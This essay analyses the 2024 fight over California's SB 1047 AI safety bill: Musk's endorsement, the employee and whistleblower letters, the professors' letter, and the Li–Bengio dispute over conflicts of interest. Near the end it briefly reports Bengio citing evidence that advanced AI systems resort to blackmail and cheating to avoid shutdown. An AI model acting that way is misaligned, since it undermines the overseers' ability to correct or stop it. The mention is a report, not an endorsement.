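A stronger version of the sceptics' argument is that Musk wanted to slow the leader, OpenAI. This strategy, a form of raising rivals' costs, would work only if the bill burdened OpenAI more than xAI. It might have, because OpenAI had far more users and so more chances for someone to misuse its models and expose it to a lawsuit. But OpenAI already had a safety policy and xAI was known for weaker safeguards, so in that respect the bill would not have burdened OpenAI more. Musk may not have made this calculation. He was suing OpenAI and may have enjoyed supporting a bill it opposed, even if doing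 so hurt his own interests somewhat.

### What a short post can show

Musk's post of 26 August does little to show whether he was mainly worried about AI or mainly wanted to hurt OpenAI. If he was worried about AI, he had reason to support a bill like SB 1047 regardless of who wrote it or what OpenAI thought of it, and if he wanted to hurt OpenAI, the company's opposition gave him a reason to support it. The timing does not help, since he posted shortly after OpenAI's letter and shortly before the vote.

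Musk's hedging is slight evidence that his endorsement was sincere. Someone campaigning against a competitor has no obvious reason to write "probably" or call the decision difficult, and Musk usually states his political opinions without qualification. His earlier record is better evidence, because he was asking for AI regulation in 2017, six years before he had an AI company that could gain from it.

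Musk risked little by posting his endorsement. It could hurt xAI only if it helped the bill become law, and the bill had already passed the Senate almost unanimously. If complying would have cost xAI $20 million and the post raised the bill's chance of becoming law by one percentage point, the expected cost to xAI would have been $200,000, which is trivial for one of the richest people in the world. Irritating his investors may have been the larger risk. Hendrycks, by contrast, gave up something of real value. xAI's head of legal also later signed an open letter supporting the bill.

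Musk's endorsement, even if sincere, was weak evidence of this particular bill's merits. He had wanted AI regulation for years and would probably have supported a badly drafted safety bill almost as readily as a good one. Anthropic's view, by contrast, changed as the bill was amended.

### Musk's later positions on AI safety

Musk's conduct over the next two years is a better test of his motives than the post. KQED reported in September 2025 that Anthropic was the first large AI company to endorse SB 53, so xAI had not yet done so. A committed supporter of state regulation should have found this narrower bill easy to back. But a company hoping to burden its rivals would also have had some reason to support it, so the lack of an endorsement from xAI counts slightly against both explanations.

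xAI's reputation for safety did not improve. In 2026, as SpaceX, which had bought xAI, prepared to sell shares to the public, former OpenAI employees wrote to investors warning of "unpriced risks" from xAI's poor safety record, according to an article posted by Encode, the group formerly called Encode Justice.

In July 2026 Musk proposed a review system that gave the state a much smaller role than SB 1047 had. The leading AI companies would hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety and give each other a week or two of early access to new models. The government would step in only if a company reported a security problem that another was failing to fix. Musk wanted to start "immediately". According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*, he doubted that officials without deep technical knowledge could judge whether a model was ready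 for release.

This is far from regulating AI like any other risky product. Governments don't let carmakers decide among themselves whether a car is safe and step in only when the carmakers disagree. The proposal would also help xAI compete, because early access would let it study its rivals' best models before release, and a rival's complaint could delay a launch. But xAI would have to open its own models to the same inspection, and fierce competitors have the skill and incentive to find each other's faults. Awkwardly for Musk, the other leading American developers already shared information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that xAI had not joined, though the forum's members did not show each other unreleased models.

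On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay arguing that developers should leave more time between major advances to test each new model properly. About an hour later, Musk wrote on X, "Dario is right." *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) described this as a shock because Musk had "pointedly not joined" earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. But Musk had signed the 2023 letter, so it would be more accurate to call the post a return to what he had said before xAI became a serious competitor.

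Altman agreed with Amodei that afternoon, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed that evening. Musk spoke before either of them, so he was not simply following his rivals. But *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Altman also promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access his employees have. Neither Wheatley nor Berkowitz mentions a similar promise from Musk. David Sacks, the investor who had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture a year earlier, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their words were "just another bid for regulatory capture". It would be fair to judge xAI, too, by whether it slows down voluntarily.

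These episodes suggest that Musk does fear AI and has for a long time. His support for government regulation has been less steady and was weaker in 2026 than in 2024. Rivalry with OpenAI probably made the 2024 endorsement more appealing to him, but it cannot explain warnings he gave years before xAI existed. The rivalry may explain why he has mainly called for restraints that would also bind his competitors, while his own company has been slow to adopt precautions that others already take.

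## Open letters from AI company employees and from Hinton and Bengio

On 9 September 2024, while the bill awaited Governor Newsom's decision, more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI published a statement supporting it. They wrote that the most powerful AI models "may soon pose severe risks", such as wider access to biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also thought it "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for such dangers and adopt reasonable safeguards, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill*.

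The claim about feasibility is more useful than the warning about biological weapons, which many outsiders could also give. People who build and test models are unusually well placed to judge whether the tests are practical, but their judgment does not establish whether Wiener had designed the audits, deadlines and penalties well.

### Who signed the employees' statement

Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's team for controlling future AI systems smarter than people until he resigned in May 2024 and joined Anthropic. Chris Olah co-founded Anthropic, and Rob Keele was head of legal at xAI. Geoffrey Hinton also signed, as a former Google employee.

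Reports of the number of signatories differ. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* gives 113 and Axios about 120, while the bill's sponsors later claimed more than 120. Only about a third were defying their employers, although Tech.co's headline suggests that they all were. Tech.co repeats a count by the San Francisco Standard, which found 37 signatories working for companies that opposed the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. The others included former employees, people who signed anonymously, and staff of companies that did not oppose the bill. The sponsors called them all "employees at frontier AI companies", even though some had left. Olah and Keele were among those who broadly agreed with their bosses.

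### What 37 signatures show about staff opinion

The 37 signatories were a tiny share of the three companies' employees. OpenAI, the smallest, had well over 1,000 employees by then, so its 15 signatories made up less than 1.5% of its staff. Google DeepMind had a few thousand employees, and Meta had about 70,000, many of whom did not work on AI.

These percentages do not measure support for the bill, because people chose whether to sign. If 15 people sign at a company with 1,500 employees, and one in ten supporters signed, the company has 150 supporters, or 10% of its staff. If only one in fifty signed, it has 750, or half. The number of signatures doesn't show which is true, or how many employees opposed the bill. The same limits apply to the opponents' letter, *Please Veto Senate Bill 1047*, which collected signatures through an online form.

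The anonymous signatures suggest that some supporters feared consequences at work. But readers cannot check an anonymous signatory's job or what they stand to gain, and signing anonymously is much less risky than signing by name.

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development, in case that ever became necessary. Fortune (2026) reports that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Concern about AI had probably grown among staff since 2024, but signing had also become easier. Employees could now sign alongside senior executives, and the statement asked for preparations, whereas SB 1047 would have put legal duties on their employers within months. Each of the 37 signatures from 2024 is therefore stronger evidence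 of conviction than a typical signature from 2026.

### What the employees risked and could gain

AI companies often pay their staff partly in shares, so a law that lowered a company's value would also have cost its employees money. That loss would probably have been small, because audits and paperwork cost little compared with what these companies were worth. The risk to their careers was more serious. Tech.co speculated that the OpenAI signatories could face the "wrath" of chief executive Sam Altman.

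OpenAI's past conduct made that fear reasonable. It had pressed departing employees to sign lifelong agreements not to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI backed down after a public outcry in May 2024, so former employees could speak more safely by September.

Signatories could also gain from the bill. Its whistleblower rules would have protected anyone who later told the state about a danger. The bill would also have made safety researchers like Leike and Olah more valuable, since every developer of a covered model would have needed people to design tests and safeguards. Leike also worked for an OpenAI competitor, which is easy to miss when he is labeled "former OpenAI." An OpenAI spokesperson later made the same point about former employees who objected to the company's restructuring plans, remarking that some of them now worked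 at Anthropic, Fortune reported.

None of these gains seems large enough to explain why people signed. A better reason for caution is that employees who worry about AI are more likely to join safety teams, know each other and sign such a letter. Their signatures are good evidence that they meant what they wrote, but the 113 signatures are much weaker evidence than 113 independent judgments would be.

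In June 2024, current and former OpenAI staff wrote in an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", that AI companies have "financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". The California State Assembly committee that reviewed SB 1047 that summer quoted the letter in its analysis and presented the bill as a way to strengthen companies' weak obligations to share what they know about AI's risks.

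### The letter from two former OpenAI employees

William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI, wrote to Newsom and the leaders of the legislature on 22 August, the day after OpenAI came out against the bill. In Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, they said they had joined the company to make its systems safe and left because they no longer trusted it to develop them "safely, honestly, and responsibly".

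As examples, they wrote that OpenAI had released GPT-4 in India in violation of its own safety procedures and had fired a colleague partly for raising security concerns. It had also threatened departing employees with the loss of "millions of dollars in vested equity". Kokotajlo had refused to sign the exit agreement and had been prepared to lose his shares. He made that sacrifice so he could criticize OpenAI freely, months before he wrote about SB 1047.

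Saunders and Kokotajlo then answered OpenAI's arguments against the bill. OpenAI wanted federal rules "rather than a patchwork of state laws", a phrase the AI researcher Gary Marcus quotes in *What former employees of OpenAI are worried about*. They replied that Congress had shown no willingness to pass meaningful rules and could override California's law if it ever did. OpenAI had also predicted that developers would leave the state. The two men pointed out that the company had made a similar threat about the European Union's AI Act without carrying it out, and that moving would not help, since the bill covered anyone doing business in California. OpenAI had already promised the White House and an international summit in Seoul to do most of what the bill required. The main difference, in their view, was that the bill would make companies show the public that they were keeping those promises.

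OpenAI responded that the letter mischaracterized its position.

Saunders and Kokotajlo's strongest argument was about the voluntary promises. A company that already does the required work has little reason to complain about its cost, though it may reasonably object to penalties and to officials judging that work. They were less convincing when they wrote that OpenAI's complaints "don't seem in good faith". Altman had asked Congress for regulation, and a company can sincerely want a single federal law and oppose a state law.

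Their examples are evidence about OpenAI's conduct and support the case for whistleblower protection particularly well. They are weaker evidence about whether SB 1047 would have prevented a catastrophe. Both men had fallen out with the company, which might have biased their account. But they also disagreed with some of the changes to the bill that its rival Anthropic had requested, even though they preferred Anthropic's approach.

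### Why four professors called the bill the "bare minimum"

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell had written to the same officials two weeks earlier, on 7 August. Bengio and Hinton had each won the Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science. Russell co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and Lessig founded Creative Commons, which provides free licenses for sharing creative work.

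Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation" because it would not require developers to get a license or permission to train or release a model, would have them assess the risks of their own models, and would not make them automatically liable for a catastrophe. The professors complained that AI systems capable of catastrophe faced fewer regulations than "sandwich shops or hairdressers".

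This description was mostly fair, although the bill's final text also required yearly outside audits, so developers would not have relied entirely on self-assessment. The comparison with sandwich shops is better rhetoric than argument, because the number of rules an industry faces is little evidence of whether they are the right ones.

Some investors had dismissed the risks as science fiction. The professors answered that if this were true, companies "should have no issue with being held accountable" for reducing them. But companies would have to pay for tests, audits and records even if the risks weren't real. The letter argues more convincingly that nobody knows exactly when or how the risks will appear, that they might appear within years, and that precautions cost little compared with the possible harm.

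The professors also rejected the claim that start-ups would leave California. They pointed to the $100 million threshold. Lennart Heim, a RAND researcher, had told TIME in June that no existing system would fall under the bill. The professors added that large companies were unlikely to abandon the world's fifth-largest economy to avoid safety tests. These points address the direct burden on start-ups, but not Andreessen Horowitz's concern about an indirect one, that start-ups might lose the free models they build on.

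The professors warned that removing the bill's basic measures would be "a historic mistake". Wiener softened the bill eight days later, but Hinton still signed the employees' statement in September, so he evidently thought the basic measures had survived. Because he signed both documents, the sponsors' totals for researchers and employees overlap.

### Hinton's and Bengio's own stakes

The professors listed their university posts in the letter but did not mention any shares, investments or paid advisory work. Hinton worked for Google until 2023, when he left to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He also invested early in Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models. Bengio co-founded Element AI, a Montreal start-up sold in 2020.

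The phrase "despite their financial stakes" fits Hinton and Bengio poorly. Hinton may have had some money at risk in Cohere, but it was far smaller than the companies the bill targeted. In 2024 neither man ran a company that expected to train a covered model or depended on one for a salary. The bill's supporters valued them because they understood the technology and were relatively independent of the companies. Bengio relied on that independence when he told TIME that companies "locked in their race for market share and profit maximization" would not solve these risks on their own.

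Hinton and Bengio still had reputations to consider. They had been warning the public about AI since 2023, and a bill based on those warnings confirmed their importance. Supporting it could also have hurt their reputations, since they had spent their careers building the technology they now called dangerous. In that sense their support went against an interest, though not a financial one.

### The dispute between Li and Bengio

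Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist, made the best-known academic case against the bill a day before the professors' letter. Li (2024) argued that the bill would harm the country's AI ecosystem and make developers liable for misuse they could not predict. She thought its "kill switch" would discourage people from building on open models, which anyone can download and modify, because they would fear losing them. In her view, universities would suffer most, since their students and researchers depend on such models. She also objected that the bill ignored bias and deepfakes, and that its $100 million threshold was arbitrary and might cover universities if public funding for AI grew.

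Bengio replied in the same magazine on 15 August, in *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (Bengio, 2024). He pointed out that the shutdown duty applied only to models under the developer's control, an exception written for open models. According to TIME, the exception was already in the bill when Li's article appeared. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) also describes it as a response to concerns from the open-source community. Gary Marcus added in an open letter to Li that developers did not have to predict every use of a model, only take reasonable precautions against a short list of catastrophes.

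Li's broader worry about open models is harder to dismiss. Bengio himself wrote that for open models much more advanced than existing ones, compliance would "not be a trivial box-checking exercise". Before releasing such a model, a developer would have had to consider whether strangers could remove the safeguards and cause a disaster. Some developers would probably have kept their best models closed, so universities would have lost access to them.

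Bengio thought this caution was worth its drawbacks because nobody can recall an open model after its release. His example was a model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child pornography, against the developer's terms. The example shows why release is irreversible, but it is a weak argument for SB 1047. If Heim was right that the bill covered no existing system, it would not have covered that model.

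Li and Bengio disagreed mainly about how dangerous future models would be. Delaying the release of an open model that could help someone kill thousands of people would be well worth some lost research, but if no such model was coming, the bill would have burdened open research without making anyone safer. Li listed bias and deepfakes as the harms that mattered. She did not answer Bengio's main argument, because she neither argued that the danger was small nor discussed biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure.

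### Whether each side applied the test of interest evenly

*Fortune* described Li only as a computer scientist, so readers of her article could not see that Andreessen Horowitz backed her start-up. TIME mentioned the backing the next day and put the company's value at $1 billion. The omission mattered because politicians relied on Li as an independent expert. Astral Codex Ten quotes a complaint that the bill's opponents in Congress cited her article prominently and that Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called her California's "top AI academic" without mentioning the company.

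However, her stake was indirect. Her company had raised $230 million and was unlikely to spend $100 million of it on one training run, so the bill posed little immediate threat to it. Her concern for universities also fits her career at least as well as it fits her investors' interests.

Two other prominent scientists who opposed the bill had more visible stakes. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, was Meta's chief AI scientist, and he warned that the bill would kill open models like those Meta gave away. Andrew Ng sat on Amazon's board and ran a fund that creates and invests in AI start-ups. He wanted lawmakers to target harmful uses such as deepfake pornography instead of regulating the models.

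The scientists with the closest ties to companies and investors thus opposed the bill, and those with weaker ties supported it. This pattern doesn't prove that money shaped their opinions, because people also choose jobs that fit their views. LeCun had good reason to work for a company that shared his enthusiasm for open models, and Hinton left Google because of his fears about AI.

Supporters judged conflicts of interest inconsistently. They faulted Li for not disclosing her investors, but the professors' letter did not disclose investments either, and Hinton's stake in Cohere, in which Li had also invested, drew no similar complaint. Scott Alexander treated Li's backing from Andreessen Horowitz as important but blamed "trolls" for calling Dan Hendrycks's equity a conflict of interest. Giving up his shares did set Hendrycks apart, but the concern was reasonable while he still held them.

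Opponents were no more consistent. Some attacked the bill's backers over their links to effective altruism, as *Fortune* (2024) reported, while relying on scientists with financial links to the bill's opponents. *Fortune* was also uneven, since it reported that Wiener's office had helped arrange Bengio's article but did not mention Li's company alongside her article. Marcus handled the matter best by assuming that Li was writing in good faith and comparing her claims with the bill.

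### Hinton's and Bengio's support for later bills

Hinton and Bengio later supported California bills of quite different kinds. In April 2025 all four people who wrote the 2024 letter joined other scholars in supporting SB 813, which proposed independent organizations, accredited by the state, to set safety standards and assess AI developers. Participation would be voluntary, and companies that took part would get some legal protection. They called this approach the "most responsive, well-designed model yet" in a letter published by Fathom (2025), a nonprofit that co-sponsored the bill. Decoded's *Voluntary AI rules are getting critics to yes* reports that less far-reaching bills like this one were winning over some opponents of SB 1047. Newsom signed SB 813 in September 2026.

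In July 2025 both men also backed SB 53, the transparency bill that became law that autumn. In a release from Encode AI (2025), Hinton called greater transparency "an important step", and Bengio cited evidence that advanced AI systems can resort to blackmail and cheating to avoid being shut down. By then Bengio was running LawZero, a nonprofit he had founded to develop safer AI, so he had a greater professional interest in the subject than in 2024.

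Their support for SB 813, which was voluntary and offered companies legal protection, suggests they didn't simply want the strictest possible rules. But they backed a law with penalties, a voluntary scheme and a transparency law within two years, so they may be willing to back almost any serious attempt to make AI safer. Their endorsement of SB 1047 is therefore better evidence that California needed some AI law than that it needed this particular bill.
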